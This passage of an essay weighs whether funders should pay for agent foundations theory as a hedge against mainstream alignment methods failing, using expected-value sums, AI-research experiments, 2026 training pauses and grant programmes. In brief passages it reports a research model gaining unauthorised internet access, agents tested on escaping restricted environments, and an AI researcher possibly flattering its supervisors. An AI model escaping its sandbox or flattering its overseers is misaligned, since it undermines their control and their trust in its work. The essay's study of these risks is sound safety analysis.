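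Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, disputed Nesov's conclusion more directly. He accepted that giving an AI a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than giving it nothing, but he guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. If powerful AI is only months or a few years away, working on theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy. He also doubted that today's agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, AI systems might build on its mistakes, and it would be better to leave them less guidance that is more reliable. He suspected that Nesov's argument appeals to theorists because it gives them a reason to continue their work.

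Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is a guess. Suppose the funder thinks there is an even chance that timelines are short, and that the theory keeps a tenth of its usefulness if they are and all of it if they aren't. On average, it keeps 55% of its usefulness. It would keep 50% if AI could not continue the work at all, so with a factor of ten, Nesov's argument adds only five percentage points. If AI could preserve half the usefulness when timelines are short, the average would be 75%.

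Nesov's route works only if people can trust AI systems to do alignment research, which is also a mainstream premise. If the mainstream fails because that premise is false, AI systems can't safely finish the theory either. The funder can count on help from AI only if the mainstream fails for another reason, such as a loss of monitorability in later, more powerful systems.

### What AI agents do with an open question

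A trustworthy AI system would also have to be good enough at the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question from an unpublished research paper, then asked the researchers who had written that paper to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

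The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full web access.

With only logistical help from people, the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

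Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but rejected them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of rethinking the approach. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

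Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. Still, two questions are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have appeared since. Pessimistic predictions about AI have been unreliable here too. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

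Both questions were also about experiments, so they provide only indirect evidence about mathematical or philosophical theory. Agent foundations needs people who can tell that a definition is worth years of work even though the first attempt to use it failed, and the agents were poor at something similar. But AI is much better at mathematics where a computer can check each proof, and some agent foundations work is of that kind.

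In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the two kinds of work to differ. He sorts research by how people check it. Sometimes a single number is enough, such as how often a model deceives people on a fixed test. Much of science can't be checked that simply, but experts can still use experiments and mathematics to agree on what works. Conceptual research can't be checked in either way before people must rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. His main example is philosophy, where some disagreements have lasted for centuries.

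Carlsmith counts work on the nature of agency as conceptual research, along with attempts to state alignment concepts more precisely, DeepMind's overall safety plan and the early papers on debate. Mainstream programmes therefore also depend on judging conceptual work. He worries most about failures to evaluate this kind of work correctly. An AI doing such research could flatter its supervisors by producing a theory that supports their existing views, and they might not notice.

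Overall, he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He already finds the best AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. He thinks people could first automate the experimental side of alignment research, then use that automated work to improve their methods for checking everything else.

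If Carlsmith is right, AI may soon be able to prove most of the theorems in a programme like agent foundations, and people will still have to judge whether those theorems are about the right thing. A commenter under Nesov's post concluded that if AI is going to take over soon, the most important things to produce now are a way to verify an approach and some evidence of whether it can work. A theory group could do this by writing down what would count as a correct answer and collecting cases on which plausible answers fail. AI systems and their supervisors could then use those cases.

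### The training pauses of 2026

A visible failure might persuade developers to pause, which could give theorists more time. Three delays in 2026 are a first indication of how much time to expect.

| Developer | What it delayed | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To strengthen and test its research environments and extend monitoring |
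| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | To improve safeguards and alignment, with no incident involved |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, where it also said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*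 (2026) is the source of the figures for Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

These delays are encouraging for one part of the funder's calculation, because they show that a developer will stop training when it sees something alarming. They are much less encouraging about time, because even 12 months, the low end of Kidd's ideal training period, is more than eight times as long as a six-week delay. The developers also used the time mainly to improve the methods they already had, as James would have predicted. Isolating a computer network is a sensible response to an agent that has reached the internet, but it doesn't require a theory of agency.

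A longer slowdown would probably need agreement between companies or a law. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole frontier. It added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Eleven weeks later, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement.

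Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the rule would apply to significantly stronger models, a regulator could extend the wait considerably, and safety work would get limited exceptions. This would resemble Kidd's moratorium on a small scale, since researchers could use the strongest available AI for alignment before developers could use it to build a successor.

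OpenAI's leaders proposed a more open-ended series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each limit. If a government enforced this rule and existing methods could not provide the proof, a theory group would have time to work, and developers would have a strong reason to consider its results. So far these are only proposals, but the funder should treat them as a reason to give some probability to a long slowdown. If a grant would be useful only in a slowdown, she still needs a realistic estimate of how likely one is.

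### Planning for short or long timelines

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, discusses which timelines people should plan for. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the good that a person's work or money would do if a given timeline turned out to be correct, so a person deciding what to do must also consider how likely each timeline is.

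The note favours focusing on timelines of two to ten years to reduce the risk that AI takes control. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should lean towards the short end, because they have opportunities to use now. Funders should lean towards 2035, because a short timeline leaves little time to start projects and train people, which makes it hard to spend a lot of money well. The note also estimates that, provided AI doesn't take control, the future would be 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. It describes these numbers as rough guesses and says that estimates made on another day might have ranked the timelines differently.

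This favours slow theoretical research more than James's advice does, but only for a funder who thinks 2035 is reasonably likely. If she gives the 2027 timeline a 60% chance and the 2035 timeline 20%, her money would have to do three times as much good on the later timeline to make planning for it equally worthwhile. The greater value of the future accounts for a factor of at most 1.5, so the extra time would have to let her money achieve at least twice as much. Theoretical research might meet that condition, since a programme that needs six years could finish by 2035 but not by 2027.

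Longer timelines may also make adoption harder. Forethought points out that people concerned with AI safety now have close links to the leading companies, so developers are more likely to try their ideas. Over ten or twenty years, governments may take over the main projects, or companies in China may take the lead. Those links could then matter much less, and researchers with a finished theory might know nobody who could use it.

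### Adoption in the running example

If the assumption shared with the mainstream has a 70% chance of being true, the theory group adds 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Suppose the funder realises that her 10% estimate covered only whether the theorists would finish a usable theory in time, not whether anybody would use it.

As before, she puts the chance that developers would notice the mainstream's failure in time at 50%. If they did, she thinks there is a 30% chance that they would adopt the theory. Assuming that neither figure depends on why the theory succeeded:

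1.4 points × 50% × 30% = about 0.2 points

The theory group now ranks below the deception tests, which add 0.4. Developers already run similar tests, so that figure needs little or no discount for the chance that they won't adopt these.

This sum leaves out the few cases where developers might adopt the theory without noticing any failure, as with James's exceptionally good method. If they did so in 5% of the cases where they noticed no failure, the group would add another 0.04 points.

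The next table shows what happens when the funder raises one of her estimates to 100% and leaves the others alone.

| Estimate | Original figure | Added by the theory group if the estimate were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers notice the failure in time | 50% | 0.4 points |
| The shared assumption is true | 70% | 0.6 points |
| Developers adopt the theory | 30% | 0.7 points |

If the shared assumption were certain to be true, the theory group would start from 4 points, as it did before the funder allowed for any overlap, and its score would be 4 × 50% × 30% = 0.6. Of the three probabilities, the chance of adoption makes the largest difference. Even if developers were certain to notice the failure, the theory group would only just match the deception tests. If the chance of noticing stays at 50%, the chance of adoption has to rise from 30% to nearly 60% for the group to match them.

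The theorists' own estimate of 10% could be less accurate than any of these figures, and an error in it would change the answer proportionally. But the funder may need years to learn whether a theory will work, while she can start asking about adoption this month. She could describe the intended result to engineers at AI companies and ask what they would have to change to use it.

The answer probably depends on what the theorists plan to deliver. If the result is a new design for AI, a company would have to give up much of what it has built to use it, so the chance of adoption might be 5%, and the group would add only 0.04 points. If the result is a test that engineers can run on an existing model, the chance might be 80%, and the group would add 0.6 points, more than the deception tests. But the test would give less protection against a change to a different kind of AI, so the funder should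 check whether the chance of success is still 10% in the cases she most wants to cover.

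## Deciding how much to fund and when to expand or stop

On the latest figures, the theory group adds 0.2 points to the overall chance of success and the deception tests add 0.4, so the funder could pay for only the tests. Daniel Dewey's estimate for agent foundations was also low, but he wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of it because he considered more than the chance of success.

- Field-building value: Dewey expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its possible dangers. Agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers, so it was a poor way to do this.
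- Replaceability: other funders and researchers were likely to neglect agent foundations. If it turned out to matter, a grant would have made a large difference.
- Readiness to use money: MIRI could have expanded its programme if it had more funds. Other technical safety work usually needed a lot of staff time as well.

Dewey was much keener on other alignment research because of its value for field-building, but considered replaceability a reason to fund at least some agent foundations work. To decide how much, he asked what it would take to keep producing evidence about whether the theory would apply to advanced AI, and to let other researchers discover it and perhaps take it up. He wanted funders to have a reasonable chance of learning whether the work was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to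 grow.

Field-building probably matters less now that far more people work on AI safety. Dewey's rule about size is still the more useful consideration, because a funder can apply it without knowing whether the theory is right. But the rule needs a group large enough to produce evidence, and since MIRI turned to policy, several much smaller groups do most of the work.

### The smallest grant that buys a hedge

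Suppose a theorist costs $250,000 a year, including administration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants of similar size, $202,000 to $258,000, for research led by individual theorists. The fund recommends grants for donors to make, and the donor for these was Jaan Tallinn.

At that price, the funder's $10 million would pay for 20 theorists for two years or five theorists for eight. Alex Altair expected his own agenda to take about six years to produce a substantial body of results. A group of 20 might spend much of its two years hiring and then run out of money before it had a theory. The smaller group therefore looks like the better choice, even though the running example has assumed that the funder spends everything in two years.

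A grant can also be too small. Suppose a programme needs four people for six years and costs $6 million. A donor who gives $600,000 and never finds anyone to provide the rest gets no hedge at all, because the money runs out after a few months, before the project delivers anything. A small grant makes more sense if it completes a budget that other donors have mostly filled, or if it pays for a pilot whose result could attract more money.

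Funding also has an upper limit. If only five people in the world are suited to a programme and willing to join it, money for a sixth has no use.

### The break-even test

A hedge that adds 0.2 points is worth its cost only if the same money would raise the mainstream's chance of success by less than 0.2 points. The full test for the theory group is:

h × (1 − m ÷ q) × n × a > g

As before, h and m are the stand-alone chances of the theory group and the mainstream, and q is the chance that everything they both need is true. Developers notice the mainstream's failure in time with probability n, and then adopt the theory with probability a. The gain from spending the money on the mainstream instead is g. With the funder's figures, the left side is again 0.2 points, and g is 0.4 based on the deception tests, so the theory group does not meet the condition.

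The next table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the mainstream's chance at 60%.

| Estimate | Original figure | Low figure and result | High figure and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory group delivers | 10% | 5%: 0.1 points | 20%: 0.4 points |
| The shared assumption is true | 70% | 65%: 0.1 points | 90%: 0.5 points |
| Developers notice the failure in time | 50% | 25%: 0.1 points | 75%: 0.3 points |
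| Developers adopt the theory | 30% | 10%: 0.07 points | 60%: 0.4 points |
| All four change together | – | 0.01 points | 3 points |

Any of these figures is reasonable, and three of the four high ones are each enough for the theory group to match or beat the tests. The answer changes by a factor of about 300 between the two extremes in the last row.

The estimate for the tests is no more reliable. It assumes that they would succeed in 1% of the cases where the rest of the mainstream fails. If the true figure is about 0.5%, the two projects come out equal. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so this calculation can't justify a confident choice between the projects.

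Replaceability is easier to investigate, and it can also reverse the answer. The calculation so far assumes that neither project could happen without the funder. But AI companies already run tests for deception, so suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody else would pay for these. Her grant then adds only 30% × 0.4, or 0.12 points, unless the other donor would spend the money saved on something equally good. If there is a 20% chance that somebody else would fund the theory group, her grant to the theorists adds 0.16 points, which makes it the better choice. She could learn a good deal about both probabilities by calling a few other funders.

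Her budget size also matters. If every $10 million removed 0.4 points of mainstream failure, $1 billion would remove all 40, which is hard to believe, so the best mainstream projects must run out well before that. A donor with $10 million can look for one of those projects, but a donor with hundreds of millions will eventually reach mainstream projects that add less than a good hedge.

### Ryan Kidd's grant to PIBBSS

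*Why I funded PIBBSS* shows how one donor handled these questions. In it, Ryan Kidd explains the $25,000 grant he made in 2024 through Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants.

Much of Kidd's case for PIBBSS was that the large AI safety funders had neglected more speculative work as they moved towards applied research, or towards basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations. He thought individual donors were well placed to support this work, and that PIBBSS would benefit from having several kinds of funder. He also liked its record of helping experienced academics from other fields, such as Adam Shai, who used an approach called computational mechanics to interpret models, and Gabriel Weil, who proposed using tort law to make AI companies liable for harm.

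Kidd didn't know how to evaluate this research, so he preferred to defer to experts and thought PIBBSS could supply the expertise. That made PIBBSS the main judge of how to spend the money it received. He knew that Nora Ammann had thought deeply about the matter when she was research director, but he did not know her successor well and had yet to discuss it with him. He also had not examined how PIBBSS chose among applicants. Selection had been hard in his own programme, so he urged PIBBSS to publish its process and invite criticism.

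Kidd said his money would change little because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a good record. He gave the minimum so that other donors would have time to consider the project, and said he might give much more if he couldn't find better grants or if PIBBSS failed to raise what it needed. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, his $25,000 pays for about five weeks of one researcher's time. That is too little to be a hedge on its own, so the grant was mostly useful for encouraging other donors. The next year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, about 40 times as much.

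Kidd's first reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving from speculative research towards mainstream interpretability. He accepted that this could open up more funding but thought it would be a mistake, because AI safety needed a home for "weird ideas".

### How a hedge loses its independence

Kidd's worry applies to any minority programme that has to raise money every year. A theory group may hire an interpretability researcher because a large funder has asked for interpretability work. She publishes sooner than the theorists and so attracts the next grant, which pays for a second interpretability researcher. After a few years the group may be doing mainstream research under its original name and leaders.

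Kidd also noted that large funders were losing interest in interpretability as well as agent foundations, so PIBBSS could have been changing direction for scientific reasons rather than for money. Experiments on real models give researchers quicker feedback, which many critics of agent foundations had asked for.

Reviewers could easily miss the loss in an annual review, because the group would look stronger. Suppose the theory group moves into interpretability and its stand-alone chance of success doubles to 20%. But it then shares more assumptions with the mainstream, and the chance that all the shared assumptions are true is only 62%. Before counting adoption, the group's marginal value is 20% × (1 − 60 ÷ 62), or 0.6 percentage points, down from 1.4 before the move.

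The change could still be worthwhile. Developers already use interpretability, so the chance of adoption might rise from 30% to 80%. With the same 50% chance that they notice the failure in time, the group would add 0.26 points, slightly more than before the move. However, the funder would lose her protection against a shift to a different kind of AI, and if she bought the hedge for that purpose, she should probably look for another one.

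A funder can slow a group's drift toward mainstream assumptions by committing money for several years, so that the group doesn't have to redesign its work for each new call for proposals. At every renewal, the funder can ask which mainstream assumption the work still doesn't depend on. A group that has changed its mind for good reasons should be able to say so without losing all its income at once.

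### What funders support now

The largest calls for proposals mostly reward mainstream research. In its 2025 call for technical safety projects, Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas, marking its favourites with a star and those for which it set a high bar with a dagger. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid the daggers and ideally choose a star. The first four areas in its guide, all starred, cover inputs that make language models break their rules, control evaluations, models with deliberately planted flaws, and new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour. To apply under control evaluations, a team had to propose realistic tasks, safeguards and a strong group of attackers. The call therefore gave theorists who needed money a clear reason to switch to experimental work.

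*The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out Schmidt Sciences' priorities for 2026, which are to explain misalignment in current AI, find measurements and remedies that generalise, and oversee systems more capable than people. The foundation is open to theory, for instance on why training produces one solution when many would fit the data. But it notes that most work on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, and it wants to encourage experiments.

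The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came closer to hedging with its Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funding totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI is one of the companies whose methods might fail, and its stated reason for contributing is the argument for hedging. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it said it wanted to fund work that would still be useful if the methods that now dominate the field failed to scale up.

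The Alignment Project also invited work close to agent foundations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, cites Vanessa Kosoy and asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the largest computers, rather than idealised agents that never could. This is the link between theory and real systems that Dewey found missing, though it might also be called drift.

UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects in detail, and they differ in how well they would serve as hedges.

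- LawZero is developing parts of Scientist AI, including a component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The aim is a system with no goals to hide, so it could help if good behaviour in tests proved misleading. But the project's awards stop at £1 million, and LawZero already had $30 million, so the grant probably changed little.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI's memory could shape its behaviour. Some of this might apply to a new kind of AI, provided that it still responded to incentives.
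- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. Such a method might replace some reliance on behavioural tests, but it would be of little use if developers stopped training neural networks.

In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open another round that summer. It has since closed applications and, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it plans other academic grants.

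Several of the people behind the project have moved to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution and, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, calls this its largest ever AI safety grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the same funder's total support for technical alignment and oversight work in 2024 at about $12 million.

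Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with automated research. Its founders argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that theory helps people judge better which automated research is promising. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If the theory succeeds, it could protect against the failure of one assumption, that good behaviour carries over from tests to situations nobody can test. It gives much less protection if people can't trust AI systems to do alignment research, because Resolution needs those systems too. Its theorists also study how neural networks learn, so a change to another kind of AI would probably set back their work as well as mainstream research.

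The clearest hedges are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of that as funding for AI. Seven of those recommendations were for agent foundations.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 |
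| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on Kosoy's agenda | $140,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 |

This is about 5% of the fund's total and roughly 1% of Resolution's grant. These programmes depend less than Resolution on future AI being built like today's, and few other donors seem eager to pay for them. As with other agent foundations work, the theory may come too late and developers may not use it.

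The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It expected to announce its main-round recommendations in September and the rest during the autumn.

Much of the field's money may soon depend on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two stock market listings. If the current approach to AI stalled and AI companies' shares fell, donors would have less to give just as theory for other kinds of AI became more valuable. A funder could reduce this risk to a hedge programme by paying for several years in advance.

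### Judging research that gives little feedback

Funders usually rely on expert review to choose among proposals, but it can go wrong when most experts share the assumption that a hedge is meant to do without. Dewey treated AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against agent foundations. Yet he also believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance for philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously. The work had won few supporters among philosophers, which he attributed to social factors and poor communication. He thought the same explanation was unlikely for AI researchers, because no comparable group of experts had studied the work and been impressed. Still, the philosophy example shows that a lack of supporters can be misleading.

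UK AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans. These criteria are sensible for most research. For a hedge, the funder should also ask what the result would be worth if mainstream methods had failed, because a proposal could score well on all five criteria without answering that question.

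Using evaluators from several schools helps only if the funder doesn't average away their disagreements. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, then revises the estimates after discussion. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each evaluator, software simulates the resulting grants, and he can adjust the outcome. In 2025 there were 12 evaluators, with six in a main track, three in a track concerned with freedom and three in one concerned with fairness. The software also created an imaginary evaluator by averaging everyone's estimates.

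For PIBBSS, the freedom track recommended $1,002,000, the main track recommended $12,000, and the fairness track and the imaginary average evaluator recommended nothing. If only the average evaluator's recommendation had counted, PIBBSS would have received no money in that round.

This doesn't show that the freedom track was right, or that its evaluators regarded PIBBSS as a hedge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made $994,000 of the total conditional on donations from elsewhere, and applicants who accepted such conditions received a boost in the calculation. The condition brings in more donors, as Kidd had wanted, but it also gives an organisation a reason to do what outside donors like. Still, a method that lets a few committed evaluators support an unusual project is more likely to find hedges than one that requires general agreement. The fund also changes its evaluators from round to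 round, so an applicant who doesn't appeal to one group may appeal to the next.

Victoria Krakovna suggests a lottery after a quality filter, which could help with borderline cases. Suppose reviewers have 101 shortlisted proposals and enough money for 60. They might agree that 30 are excellent and 11 should be rejected, then draw 30 of the remaining 60 at random. This would save the time they now spend on distinctions they can't really make. Because chance would decide which of those 60 were funded, the funder could later compare winners with losers and learn whether the grants had made a difference.

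A lottery is of little use to a donor comparing two proposals, who would do better to investigate how replaceable her money is.

### What vaccine funding can teach

Vaccine developers often face a similar choice under better conditions. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed supported COVID-19 vaccines based on several different technologies, because nobody knew which would work. Coefficient Giving is doing something similar for Strep A, a bacterium that kills more than 600,000 people a year. *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million* reports that the organisation's new fund has raised just over $140 million and will support a range of approaches, testing several vaccines in parallel.

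The comparison supports paying for methods that would fail for different reasons and preparing early for later stages. The Strep A fund intends to plan for distribution before it has a vaccine, and an alignment funder could likewise talk to developers about adoption before a theory is finished.

The comparison with vaccines fails when funders have to judge results. Researchers can count how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill, and every vaccine for the disease has to pass much the same test. Scientists working on Strep A can even expose volunteers to the bacterium under controlled conditions and learn quickly whether a vaccine works. No one can run such a trial on a theory about AI more capable than people. Researchers in two alignment programmes might not even agree on what counts as success, and a model that only pretended to be safe could pass a test they both used.

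A second vaccine is also useful after the first has worked, because it adds to the supply and may suit other patients. In the running example, a second solution to alignment adds nothing. The vaccine funder can therefore be less careful about overlap.

### Staged grants and reasons to stop

Funding in stages lets a funder begin before she is confident. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that eventually became MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes. Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2019. This is only one success, though, and the letter gave the funder a chance to present its best examples.

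The funder can use the break-even table to see when staging is worthwhile. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to all four high figures being right, 10% to all four low ones, and 80% to her original estimates. The theory group then adds 0.46 points on average, slightly more than the tests add, and 0.3 of that comes from the case where all four high figures are right.

She could instead give the group $2 million and decide later how to spend the other $8 million. If the first stage reveals which case is true, she continues funding the group only in the optimistic case, where it adds 3 points. Otherwise she spends the $8 million on tests, which add 0.32 points at the same rate as before. The average is 10% × 3 + 90% × 0.32, or 0.59 points, which is better than funding either project in full. But if the first stage reveals the optimistic case only half the time, the average falls to 0.45, no better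 than funding the theory in full from the start. Staging is therefore worth the trouble only if the first $2 million can produce evidence that would change her mind.

Resolution's grant is also staged. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Those conditions are easy to check and reduce the risk of giving an organisation more than it can use. But they measure Resolution's growth, and it could meet them without learning whether its theory works.

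The funder and the group should agree on what would count as scientific progress before the first payment. Dewey admitted he wasn't sure how many strong supporters among AI researchers it would take to change his mind about agent foundations. If a funder leaves such questions open, she can explain away almost any result later. The next table lists possible signs of progress for the theory group.

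| Question | Expand | Hold | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the theory tell which small networks have a goal? | It succeeds on networks that outsiders chose | It succeeds only on the group's own examples | It keeps failing, and the group can't name another kind of AI for which it should work |
| Would developers use it? | A developer tries it at its own expense | Engineers can say what they would still need | Nobody outside the group can say what they would do with it |
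| Is it still independent? | It could work without a premise the funder doubts | Part of the group has moved to mainstream work | Almost all the work needs that premise |
| How is the mainstream doing? | An important premise has visibly failed | There is no clear change | Strong evidence shows that its methods work on much more capable systems |

The last row is easy to overlook because it doesn't concern the group's own work. Dewey wrote that serious problems with his preferred alternative, training AI to reason as people do, would make him more hopeful about agent foundations. Similarly, OpenAI's falling ability to monitor written reasoning is a reason to look again at any hedge that could work without such monitoring, even if the hedge has produced nothing new that year.

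"Hold" should mean giving the group enough money to stay together. Theorists take years to train, so a funder who halves the budget whenever progress slows may lose the people who made the hedge possible. She should also set review dates to suit the research. Demanding results every year could push the group towards easy theorems or towards the mainstream, while a review after three years would leave time for a serious attempt at the small-network test.

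Some signs will conflict. If developers like the theory but it fails on networks that outsiders chose, the developers' interest isn't a good enough reason to keep funding it. Someone who didn't approve the original grant should help decide whether to continue, because the person who chose the project has a reason to keep defending it.

When a funder ends her support, she can pay for a final few months in which the group writes down what it tried and why it failed. Resolution is looking for a co-founder who will help sustain a culture of celebrating negative results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A small theory group is less likely to publish a failure if doing so would keep its members from getting their next jobs. If the funder promises the final payment at the start, the members can report that the theory doesn't work and still have time to find other work.
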